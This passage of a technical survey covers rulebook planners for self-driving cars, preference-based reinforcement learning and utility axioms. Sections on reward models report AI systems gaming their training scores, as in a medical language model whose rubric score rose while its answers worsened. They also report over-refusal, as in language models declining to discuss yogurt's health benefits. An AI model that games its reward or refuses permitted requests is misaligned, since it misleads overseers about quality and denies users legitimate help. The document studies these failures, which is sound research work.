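No single ratio between the weights is large enough to rank every pair of trajectories correctly, although some ratio is large enough for any particular pair. Penlington and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2024 as *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies*, therefore change the weights as the search proceeds. At the start, the lower rules have substantial weight and help steer the search. Their weights then shrink toward zero relative to those of the rules above, so that any two trajectories are eventually ranked correctly.

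How fast the weights shrink strongly affects whether the search finds the optimum. In a toy problem, every point on either of two parallel lines satisfies the top rule, and the lower rule is best satisfied at a point on one of them. The researchers ran the search from 10,000 random starting points. When the lower rule's weight shrank exponentially, only 2.5% of the searches reached the optimum. When it shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, 73.5% did, and with a still slower schedule, all of them did. If the weight vanishes too soon, the search settles near the first point where it satisfies the top rule.

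The theorem behind the method guarantees only that the search approaches points where no small change improves the top rule. These points may be good only locally, and the theorem doesn't determine how well they do on lower-ranked rules. Rule-by-rule optimization with the same kind of solver has the same guarantee.

### When a negligible gain decides

The main objection to strict priority is that a small difference on a higher rule, the same ε that makes fixed weights fail, outweighs any difference on a lower one. Halder and colleagues compare a trajectory that scores 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower with one that scores 3.006 and 2, where lower scores are better. Strict priority selects the first, which hardly any designer would want.

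The usual solution is to keep the priorities but make the scores coarser, as Wongpiromsarn's risk thresholds do. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, thresholds also reduce computation because the planner has to optimize only for rules whose thresholds it can't meet. Halder and colleagues go further and sort each score into bins. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h might count as the same violation, while exceeding it by 10 km/h falls into a much worse bin.

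Coarser scores can reverse the order of two trajectories. In the example with the broken-down vehicle, *R* makes slightly more progress than *Q*, so *R* ranks higher on the exact scores. But both fall into the same progress bin, so *Q* wins on the lane rule when scores are binned. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted the difference in progress to matter. Halder and colleagues tested the effect on a simple linear system with eight rules, for which they could compute the exact optimum. In one case with five bins per rule, the binned solution violated the second rule more than necessary, which allowed it to satisfy the third rule when the exact optimum could not. Over 10,000 random cases, finer bins brought the binned and exact solutions closer together.

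Binning also doesn't fully answer the objection, because a negligible gain that crosses the edge of a bin still outweighs all lower-ranked rules. A designer could instead ignore any *difference* smaller than some threshold, but that can produce cyclic preferences.

I think the reply is still good enough for most rules, provided that the designer chooses the bins deliberately.

 

### A sampling planner for signal temporal logic

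The bins are what allow Halder and colleagues to replace the sequence of optimizations with one. Their planner works in four steps:

1. It takes rules written in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for quantities such as speed and position, and computes how badly a trajectory violates each.
2. It sorts each violation into a bin.
3. It combines the bin numbers into one whole number, as in the binary example above.
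4. It searches for the trajectory with the lowest number. It draws 1,000 random variations on a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, simulates them, and shifts the sequence toward those that did best. It repeats this 20 times with smaller variations and fewer samples, and returns the best trajectory it has seen.

The combined number jumps whenever a score crosses into another bin, so gradient-based methods don't work, but random sampling does.

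The violation measure in step 1 combines the size of a violation with its duration. If it used only the largest distance outside the lane, *P* and *Q* would tie, because both go equally far outside it. With a measure based only on duration, a simulated car drove off the road and did not return.

The researchers tested the planner with 12 rules on 1,750 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public benchmark. Collision avoidance and the vehicle's limits were pass/fail, and each of the other ten rules had 31 levels of violation. The planner took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for rule-by-rule optimization using the same sampling method. The rule-by-rule version also found no feasible solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, because it had to discard every sample that failed to match the best scores from earlier stages. Where it found one, the two methods produced nearly identical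 violations. Against five other solvers that used about as many samples, the planner matched or beat the other solver in 74% to 93% of scenarios, depending on the solver.

To gain this speed, the planner gives up distinctions within a bin and any assurance that the search has found the best trajectory. It still takes 0.38 seconds, longer than the 0.2-second interval at which the simulated car replans. Halder and colleagues intend the planner for cases in which an ordinary planner has found no way to comply with every rule. A human operator or an automated check should then approve the deliberate violation. Without approval, the car should carry out a fail-safe maneuver.

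### Tiered slack variables in real time

In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) give up strict priority among rules to make planning faster. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, Daimler Truck's self-driving truck company. Their controller uses *model predictive control*, which means it plans three seconds ahead, carries out the first tenth of a second, and plans again.

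The controller sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Each rule becomes a constraint that the plan may violate by some amount, called a *slack variable*. All the rules in a tier share one slack at each time step. The planner minimizes a total that includes the square of every slack, multiplied by 10⁸ for safety, 10⁵ for regulation, 10² for comfort and 1 for efficiency. Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed have no slack.

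On a workstation, the median plan took 28 milliseconds to compute, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds. Limiting the solver to 90 milliseconds reduced the slowest time to 104 milliseconds, but about 12% of the optimizations then stopped early and returned an unfinished plan. Such a plan can describe a motion the car can't perform. In the worst case, the plan's next position was 15.5 meters from where its steering and acceleration commands would take the car. The controller therefore keeps the commands and recomputes the position from them.

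The researchers simulated 150 complex scenarios based on Waymo's recordings of real traffic. They measured compliance with each rule as the percentage of time steps without a violation, so rules that seldom apply score high almost automatically. The controller averaged 93.6% across 16 safety and traffic rules, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human driver. A simple path-following controller reached 91.8%, and a planner that picks the best of 15 proposals reached 91.5%. Giving all four tiers the same weight widened the gap to the human driver from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising every weight to 10⁸ widened it to 1.03, so the improvement came from the order of the weights rather than their overall size.

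The near-tie with the human driver hides some losses. Compliance fell by 2.9 points on staying off non-traversable surfaces and by 2.3 on the speed limit, while it rose by 2.6 on following distance. These changes offset each other in an average but not in a rulebook, and this one ranks staying off non-traversable surfaces far above following distance.

The weights permit similar trades within a single plan. Going 3 centimeters further past the road-edge margin at one time step adds a penalty of 10⁸ × 0.03² = 90,000. Exceeding the speed limit by 1 meter per second adds a penalty of 10⁵ × 1² = 100,000. Other things being equal, the planner will go past the margin to avoid speeding, even though the road edge belongs to the safety tier.

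Larger weights would reduce such violations but not eliminate them, because the penalty is squared. Suppose that violating a rule by an amount *s* lowers the rest of the total by *bs*. With a squared penalty, the planner minimizes *ws*² − *bs*, and the best choice is *s* = *b*/(2*w*), which is above zero for any finite weight. With a linear penalty, it minimizes *ws* − *bs*, and the best choice is *s* = 0 whenever *w* exceeds *b*. Hajieghrary and colleagues knew this and chose squares because the solver was more reliable with them.

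*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, works out the general case for convex problems, in which every local optimum is a global one. It shows how to compute which weights on plain penalties give exactly the lexicographic optimum. Each weight only has to be large enough that violating its rule never lowers the total penalty, so the weights can be close together, although engineers usually assume they must be far apart. In nine of eleven classes of driving scenario, nearly equal weights worked. In the other two, the comfort weight had to be at least about 89, but the customary ratio of 100:10:1 set it to only 10.

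The appropriate weight for a violation changes with the scene. No single set of weights stayed valid throughout an episode, and the typical set was already invalid at the researchers' next check. They suggest monitoring the weights and returning to rule-by-rule optimization when the weights become invalid, but their monitor detects only some of these cases.

### Optimal among the trajectories searched

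*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) defines a plan as lexicographically optimal if no other valid plan that solves the task beats it. A planner that compares a finite list of candidates can guarantee only that no other candidate on the list beats its choice. Veer and colleagues select the best of 7,776 rough trajectories and then improve it locally. The sampling method of Halder and colleagues approaches the true optimum in theory as the number of samples grows, but any real run stops after a finite number. In their linear test problem, its combined score averaged 0.26% above the true optimum.

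Local search can miss much better trajectories, as a scenario from Penlington and colleagues shows. A traffic jam fills the car's lane, and a vehicle from the free lane on the left cuts in ahead and brakes. The rulebook ranks arriving on time above staying in the lane, so the car should move left. In 15 variants of the scenario, rule-by-rule optimization kept the car behind the jam every time. Lexicographic Descent, with the same number of solver steps, changed lanes in 14 and produced the better trajectory in 13. In the other two, the car briefly exceeded the speed limit or ended up on the shoulder. Across all 15 variants, Lexicographic Descent's average violations of the top three rules were higher than those of the rule-by-rule planner, so a few bad runs can undo its advantage on the highest-ranked rules.

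A better trajectory than the one a planner outputs may therefore exist, and checking for one requires a separate search, as in the pass/fail test of Xiao and colleagues. Even a perfect search would find only the best trajectory for the predicted future, and both 2026 planners predict that every other road user will keep its current velocity.

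## Learning a ranking from human comparisons

A rulebook needs a violation score for every rule, but some qualities are easier to recognize than to score. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, taught small drones to fly loops and figure eights. They found that hand-written scores for such maneuvers agreed with human judgment only 60.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin flip. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* avoids hand-written scores. People compare examples of behavior, a program fits a reward model to their answers, and the system learns a policy that the model scores highly.

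### The training loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a function that assigns a number, the *reward*, to each step, and the policy learns by trial and error to collect more of it. A trajectory's *return* is the total reward over its steps. Higher returns are better, unlike violation scores, where lower is better.

Most preference-based methods replace the programmer's function with a loop that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled up to neural networks:

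1. The current policy acts and produces trajectories.
2. A program cuts short segments from them and shows a person two at a time, as clips lasting one to two seconds. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or answers that they can't compare them.
3. The program fits the reward model to all the answers so far. It discards the pairs that people couldn't compare.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the return that the reward model computes. The new policy behaves differently, which supplies new segments for step 2.

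### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how returns relate to people's answers. The usual one is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(*x*) is the return of segment *x*, the probability that a person prefers *x* to *y* is

> P(*x* ≻ *y*) = exp R(*x*) / (exp R(*x*) + exp R(*y*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(*x*) − R(*y*)))).

If two outcomes have returns of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is e² / (e² + e), or 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is about 0.73. Equal returns give 0.5, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993 for the outcome with the higher return. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

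The reward model's *loss* on a pair is −log P of the person's answer. With returns of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first segment and 1.31 if they chose the second. If they called the segments equal, the program averages the two losses, and the average is lowest when the returns are equal. Fitting the model means adjusting it to reduce the total loss over all pairs. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better segment is obvious.

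### Different rewards, same comparisons

The formula uses only the difference between the two returns. Returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the probability as long as the segments are equally long. The constant matters once the policy can influence how long a run lasts, because a positive constant rewards longer runs and a negative one penalizes them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) traces some poor results to this ambiguity and adds 50 segment pairs to help determine the constant.

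If every state *s* is assigned a number Φ(*s*), adding Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step can also leave the probabilities unchanged. Over a whole trajectory, these additions sum to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If all the trajectories start in the same state and end in the same state, every return shifts by the same amount.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for endless trajectories in which later rewards count for less. Comparison probabilities for complete trajectories determine the reward, with two exceptions. They leave open shifts of this kind in which Φ is the same at every possible starting state, and they leave open the reward of steps that cannot be reached from any starting state. If people also compare fragments of every length, down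 to single steps, the probabilities determine the reward of every possible step.

Doubling returns of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 keeps their order but raises the probability of choosing the higher one to 0.88. People who err more often on close pairs therefore reveal how large the gaps between returns are as well as their order, whereas people who always pick the higher return reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring the gaps this way relies on unlimited data and on people making mistakes exactly as the formula assumes. In practice, the data support the order of trajectories better than the gaps between them, which matter when a policy has to choose between gambles.

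### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the learner and used only to measure its success. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. The learner never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of learner trained on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress toward passing another car. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single run.

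"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also describes training behaviors for which nobody had a reward function. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips and land upright. People needed three to five seconds per comparison and gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's experience.

### How many comparisons, and which ones

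A comparison of two whole trajectories doesn't show which step made the difference. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much data learning then requires. To find a policy within ε of the best one, their algorithm needs a number of trajectories that grows as *CH*³/ε², where *H* is the number of steps and *C* measures how much the situations reached can vary between policies. They also proved that learning from pairwise comparisons can be as efficient as learning from the total reward.

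Some problems covered by that guarantee are still very hard. Chen and colleagues constructed one with only two steps and a reward function with *d* parameters. If the learner sees a reward after each step, about *d*²/ε² trajectories are enough, but if it sees only the total reward, the number needed grows exponentially in *d*. They also showed that fitting the reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because a wrong model can keep the policy from gathering the data that would correct the model. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating the rewards and the value of each action together.

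Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much a language model that chooses among candidate responses can gain from *M* comparisons. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses. If the quality of responses varies independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the comparisons give no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2*M*. The best of *n* such draws is on average at most σ√(2 log *n*) above the mean. The limit is about 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and about 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by little more than a third.

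Independence is a strong assumption, because a reward model is meant to generalize from some responses to others, but the prediction still held up in experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained much smaller models on its answers, and measured the highest quality achieved by selecting responses with each small model. A curve in √(log *M*) explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. For the smallest models, a curve in plain log *M* fit about equally well, so the experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root.

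If extra labels add so little, it matters which pairs people see. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Merk and colleagues use equal shares of random pairs, pairs on which their models disagree, and pairs that match a recent trajectory with an older one. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) searches all stored behavior for pairs that look both promising and uncertain. On simulated robot-arm tasks, its full method needed less experience on average than earlier methods, although a program answered the queries instead of people.

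*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts with old comparisons by an imperfect rater. Its algorithm draws two plausible guesses about the rewards and the environment, computes the best policy for each guess, runs both policies, and collects a judgment of which trajectory is better. It learns a better policy if it also has information about how consistent and knowledgeable the rater was.

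### Measuring agreement with people

Merk and colleagues report that their method reached 88.4% of the performance of a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference-based method. They measured performance with the hand-written reward, which agreed with people only 60.7% of the time. The result shows that the method can recover a reward from comparisons, but it is weaker evidence that people like the flying.

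A more direct test compares the reward with people's rankings. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a coefficient based on Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. Without ties, it is the share of pairs on which the reward and the person agree minus the share on which they disagree. It runs from −1 to 1, and a reward that agrees with the person on 75% of the pairs scores 0.5.

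In their study, 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All could see the returns their weights gave to each pair of clips, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained policies on the finished reward functions. Policies from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other group. With so few participants, the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

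Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a loss for training reward models. When a model ranks a pair wrongly, the Bradley–Terry loss grows with the gap between the two returns, so a few mislabeled pairs can distort the fit. The new loss is at most 2 for any pair. In a racing simulator, models trained with it captured different driving styles more distinctly.

### What exactly is the specification?

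A rulebook is a specification that someone can read and apply. When a ranking is learned from human comparisons, it is less clear what the specification is. It could be the people's judgments, the finite set of labels that records some of them, or the model fitted to those labels, and a policy may comply with one of these and violate another.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that brings this out. A system can answer a prompt in three ways. The reward model is partly right, but it also gives credit for an irrelevant feature that *w* has in abundance:

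| Answer | Frequency before training | Acceptability to people | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| *v* | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| *w* | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Suppose people compare answers sampled from the untrained system, which gives *w* so rarely that every labeled pair consists of *u* and *v*. A policy that always answers *w* violates the people's judgments, because they consider *w* the worst answer. It complies with the labels, because nobody compared *w* with anything, so no label ranks another answer above it. It also complies with the model's scores, because *w* scores highest. A policy that always answers *u* complies with the judgments and the labels but violates the model's scores.

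The designer cares about the judgments, but they depend on whom the designer asks and how. In one of Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and the policy learned faster as a result, so the instructions were in effect part of the specification. A group's majority preferences may even form a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

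An auditor can read the labels, but they compare so few trajectories that almost any new behavior complies with them. The learned reward model has the opposite problem because, as a total order, it ranks every pair of trajectories, including pairs unlike any that people judged. Its rankings can also depend on the training run that produced it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, demonstrates failures when a learned reward model is reused to train a new policy from scratch. A reward model that works only with the policy it was trained alongside is a poor candidate for a standalone specification.

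It seems best to treat human judgments as the specification, the labels as evidence about those judgments, and the model as a measure that may be inaccurate. Developers then have to show that the model is accurate for the policy they trained.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough

The standard test of a reward model is its *accuracy*, the share of pairs held out from training that it ranks correctly. In the example, if we draw pairs of different answers from the untrained system, about 92% consist of *u* and *v*. The model ranks these correctly and every pair that includes *w* incorrectly, so its accuracy is about 92%, which looks good.

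In *best-of-N* sampling, the system draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. With one draw, the average acceptability is 0.74. With four draws it rises to 0.84, because the system now usually returns *u* rather than *v*. With a hundred draws it falls to 0.47, because *w* appears at least once 87% of the time and is returned whenever it appears. The average score keeps rising as draws are added, from 0.55 to 0.64, while the model and its accuracy on the original pairs stay the same.

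This happens more generally because an answer can score highly by being good or by being overrated. The harder a policy optimizes the score, the more it favors overrated answers, and if these were rare before training, the held-out pairs include few of them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy relative to a distribution of pairs and warn that accuracy on a public benchmark can mislead when the policy's own outputs differ from those in the benchmark.

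Some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks everything correctly. If the model in the example had underrated *w* instead, optimization would have avoided it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the harm depends on how well the model scores the best responses, rather than on its average error.

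Razin and colleagues prove that even a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can train a policy extremely slowly. This happens when the model gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce, so the policy stays close to where it started. A less accurate model with wider gaps between its scores may then produce a better policy in the same time.

### Measured cases

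*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a case much like the one with three answers. Language models trained mainly for harmlessness refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a separate model not used in training penalized them. The problem didn't appear on a second dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusing was correct, so testing on held-out pairs from that dataset would not have revealed it.

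*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on a language model trained on medical questions, with rewards based on written grading criteria instead of comparisons. At first the training score and an independent reference score rose together. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%. On science questions the reference score fell 22 points from its peak. Leo Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with learned reward models in 2023, so it can happen with any imperfect score that a policy optimizes hard enough, whether or not the score comes from comparisons.

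### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to keep asking people about what the policy does now. Once the system in the example starts answering *w*, new pairs will include *w*, people will rank it last, and the model can learn from that. Christiano and colleagues tested skipping this step by collecting all the labels at the start. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies repeated endlessly.

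*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline in quality, but that each round helps less than the one before. Every round of training also changes the policy, so the last labels describe the policy before its final change. To learn about the final policy, developers need a batch of comparisons on its behavior that they don't use for further training. That batch still covers only the situations in which they ran the policy.

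### Penalties for uncertainty

Developers can also discourage the policy from producing trajectories that the reward model scores unreliably. One method trains several reward models and lowers the score of a trajectory on which they disagree. This method misses mistakes that all the models share, so if every model rewards the irrelevant feature of *w*, the wrong ranking goes unpenalized. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it.

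Both Merk and colleagues and Nabail and colleagues do the reverse and add a bonus where their models disagree, so that the policy explores those regions and people can label what it finds. This makes sense while people are still labeling. Afterwards, the bonus would only draw the policy toward behavior that nobody has judged, and Nabail and colleagues stop planning with it once they have used up their labels.

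Training can also limit how far the policy moves from the original one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that used to be rare. Aouad and colleagues' analysis implies that the permitted divergence should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. With a smaller limit, the policy misses improvements that the data support, and with a larger one, it risks exploiting the model's errors. The limit reduces the damage from misranking, but it also restrains good changes and does not identify where the misranking is.

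### Learning an automaton instead

A neural reward model is hard to inspect, so people usually discover its mistakes through the policy's behavior. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) learn a more readable model, a finite automaton, in which each event moves the system from one state to the next. Each state has a rank, and trajectories are compared by the ranks of the states they end in. Trajectories with equal ranks tie, and because the ranks are only partially ordered, some trajectories may be incomparable.

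In one example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most prefers that it visit tulips first and then another kind of flower. Visiting only tulips and visiting two kinds but starting with daisies or orchids both rank below that, and are incomparable with each other. The worst outcome is visiting no flowers, only daisies or only orchids. The bee starts in a state with the lowest rank. If it visits a tulip, it moves to the "only tulips" rank, and visiting a daisy after that moves it to the top. If it visits the daisy first, it stays at the lowest rank, and visiting a tulip then moves it to the rank for two kinds in the less preferred order.

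The learner is not given the goals or their order. It gets pairs of event sequences, each labeled to show which sequence is better, that they tie, or that they are incomparable. It uses the "incomparable" labels, which Christiano and colleagues discard. It first infers a partial order from the labels. It then builds a tree with a branch for every sequence in the data, and merges states to obtain a smaller automaton that also covers sequences nobody compared.

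The learned automaton defines a preorder by construction. A person can trace why it ranks one trajectory above another, and formal methods can work with it directly. Rahmani and Fu prove that the algorithm recovers the smallest automaton equivalent to the true one if the data form a *characteristic sample*, meaning they contain enough comparisons to distinguish the true automaton's states and ranks. This guarantee is much stronger than held-out accuracy because it covers every sequence of events, however rare.

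The condition is hard to check, though, because the comparisons a characteristic sample must contain depend on the true automaton, which is unknown. The guarantee also assumes that every label is correct, while Christiano and colleagues had to allow for one random answer in ten. Without a characteristic sample, finding a small automaton that fits the labels can be very hard. Rahmani and Fu show that deciding whether any automaton with at most *k* states fits them is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently.

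Readability also has limits. The grading criteria in *Rubric Dropout* were written in plain language, but the language model still learned to raise its score while its answers got worse. An automaton is less open to interpretation than plain language, but it ranks sequences of detected events. If the bee's camera mistakes a daisy for a tulip, even a perfectly learned automaton assigns the flight the wrong rank.

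## From ranking outcomes to ranking policies under uncertainty

The automaton for the robot bee ranks finished flights. But the bee has to choose a policy before takeoff, and since rain can interrupt any flight, each policy produces a probability distribution over flights. A ranking of outcomes often doesn't determine which distribution is better.

Suppose a designer ranks three outcomes of a delivery, from best to worst, as arriving on time, arriving an hour late, and breaking down on the way. One policy always arrives an hour late. Another takes a rough shortcut, with an even chance of arriving on time or breaking down. The ranking alone doesn't determine which policy is better, because it is consistent with different values for the outcomes. If they are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, the late policy has an expected value of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.5. If they are worth 1, 0.1 and 0, the late policy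 has an expected value of only 0.1, so the shortcut is better.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms add

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences can be represented by numbers like these. They considered preferences over *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, apply their theorem to policies by treating each policy as a lottery over trajectories. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, the axioms are:

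- *Total preorder*: the preferences are transitive and compare every pair of lotteries.
- *Continuity*: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture of L and N is worse than M.
- *Independence*: L ≻ M holds exactly when L still beats M after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

Preferences satisfy all three axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some function *u* from trajectories to numbers, called a *utility function*.

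In the delivery example, the axioms imply that there is exactly one probability *p* at which the designer is indifferent between arriving late for certain and a gamble with probability *p* of arriving on time and 1 − *p* of breaking down. The designer can then assign a utility of 1 to arriving on time, *p* to arriving late, and 0 to breaking down. Independence allows the designer to replace "arriving late" with the equivalent gamble inside any larger lottery, so these three utilities are enough to compare any two lotteries over the outcomes. The theorem guarantees that *p* exists, but the designer still has to choose its value because the ranking of the three outcomes doesn't determine it.

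Strict priorities violate continuity. Suppose a designer ranks policies by their probability of a collision, and compares expected delay only when those probabilities are equal. Arriving safely on time ranks above arriving safely but late, which ranks above a collision. Continuity requires that some mixture of arriving safely on time and colliding rank above arriving safely but late. But every such mixture includes some chance of a collision, so it ranks below arriving safely but late, even if that chance is one in a billion. This ranking does satisfy the other two axioms.

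This also means that large weights no longer reproduce strict priority. With Halder and colleagues' weights of 32 for a collision, 4 for progress and 1 for the lane, the weighted total ranked every trajectory correctly. But a policy that always violates the lane rule by one point has an expected total of 1, while a policy that is perfect except for a 1% chance of a collision has an expected total of 0.32. Lower totals are better, so the policy that risks a collision ranks higher. The same happens for any collision risk below 1 in 32. Raising the collision weight lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero.

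Subramani and colleagues prove that no other formula would work. In their example, a system makes two choices in a row, each between two actions. The designer prefers policies with a higher probability of one action at the first step, and breaks ties by preferring a higher probability of another action at the second. Only four trajectories are possible, but the probabilities vary continuously, so Debreu's argument about pairs of real numbers applies, and no function from policies to numbers reproduces the ordering.

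It's debatable whether this counts against utility functions or against strict priority. Anyone who drives to work accepts a small risk of a crash to save time, a tradeoff that continuity allows but strict priority over probabilities forbids.

Incomplete rankings violate the total-preorder axiom instead. A designer who has no view on whether lane keeping matters more than clearance will leave some lotteries uncompared as well. No single utility function can represent that, because any two numbers are comparable. But a list of utility functions can represent an incomplete ranking of finitely many outcomes, with *x* ≽ *y* whenever *x* scores at least as high as *y* on every function in the list. (Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person's preferences can be incomplete.)

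### What a reward can express

Standard reinforcement learning assumes more than the existence of a utility function. It also assumes that rewards are *Markov*, meaning that the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. David Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories, there are tasks that no Markov reward captures.

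Subramani and colleagues adapt one of these tasks. Their version can be pictured as a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms, starting in either with equal probability, and shows a red or a green light in each. The designer wants different colors in the two rooms and doesn't care which room gets which. In the second room, green must therefore earn more than red if the robot showed red in the first, and less than red if it showed green. No Markov reward can meet both conditions, because the reward in the second room doesn't depend on what the robot did in the first.

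The reward fails here because it depends on only one step at a time. A temporal-logic formula requiring the colors to alternate gives the right ordering, and so does a reward that can depend on the previous light. A rule in a rulebook can also express the task, since it scores the whole trajectory. Many learned reward models can't, because they assign a reward to each step and add up the results.

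Scoring whole trajectories also fails to capture some rankings of policies, as Subramani and colleagues show with two trajectories, A and B. A policy chooses A with probability *p* and B otherwise. The designer wants *p* to be at least one half and has no other preference, so all policies that meet this condition tie, and each beats every policy that doesn't. If a function *f* from trajectories to numbers reproduced this ordering through expected values, the ties among policies that meet the condition would require *f*(A) = *f*(B), but then all policies would tie, including those that don't meet it.

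1. Always choosing A beats always choosing B, so *f*(A) > *f*(B).
2. Always choosing A ties with choosing A half the time, so *f*(A) = ½*f*(A) + ½*f*(B).
3. The second line simplifies to *f*(A) = *f*(B), which contradicts the first.

This ordering violates independence. Always choosing A beats always choosing B, but mixing each policy equally with always choosing A produces two policies that tie.

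Safety requirements often have the same form as this example, even if it may look artificial. A designer might demand that the probability of a collision stay at or below 0.1% and give no credit for lowering it further. This limit forbids the car from performing a maneuver that carries a 1% risk. Oddly, it allows the car to pick a random number from one to ten and perform the maneuver only when it gets a one, because the overall risk is then 0.1%. A designer who objects to the maneuver would presumably object to that policy as well, which is some reason to accept independence here.

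Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives and argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. All 17 produce a total order of policies, so none can leave two policies incomparable. Designers who start from a partial ranking of trajectories therefore need another way to extend it to policies.

### Giving each rule a risk measure

Wongpiromsarn extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes by measuring risk separately for each rule. The method compares the car's possible plans, each of which fixes the car's own motion in advance. A plan is a simple policy, since the full trajectory also depends on how other people respond. A set of scenarios with probabilities describes those responses, and the same scenario can lead to different outcomes under different plans.

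For each rule, a plan therefore produces a distribution of violation scores instead of a single score. The designer chooses a *risk measure* ρ, which turns the distribution into one number, and a threshold γ, the largest acceptable risk. The plan's new score on the rule is the excess:

> max(ρ − γ, 0).

Four risk measures are common:

- the *expected value*, or probability-weighted average;
- the *worst case*;
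- the *value at risk* (VaR) at level α, the smallest score that the violation stays at or below with probability at least α;
- the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α, roughly the average over the worst 1 − α share of cases.

Different rules can use different measures, and the resulting ranking of plans is always a preorder. Each plan has one nonnegative score per rule and the priorities are unchanged, so this is an ordinary rulebook whose objects are plans. Censi and colleagues' theorem applies to every finite rulebook, whatever its scores.

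Wongpiromsarn also proves that the choice of an optimal plan can always be explained by a trade-off. If an alternative has a lower excess risk on one rule, it has some probability of doing worse than the optimal plan on a rule of no lower priority. The proof requires only that the risk measure never assign a higher risk to a plan whose violations are no larger than another's in any scenario, which is true of all four measures.

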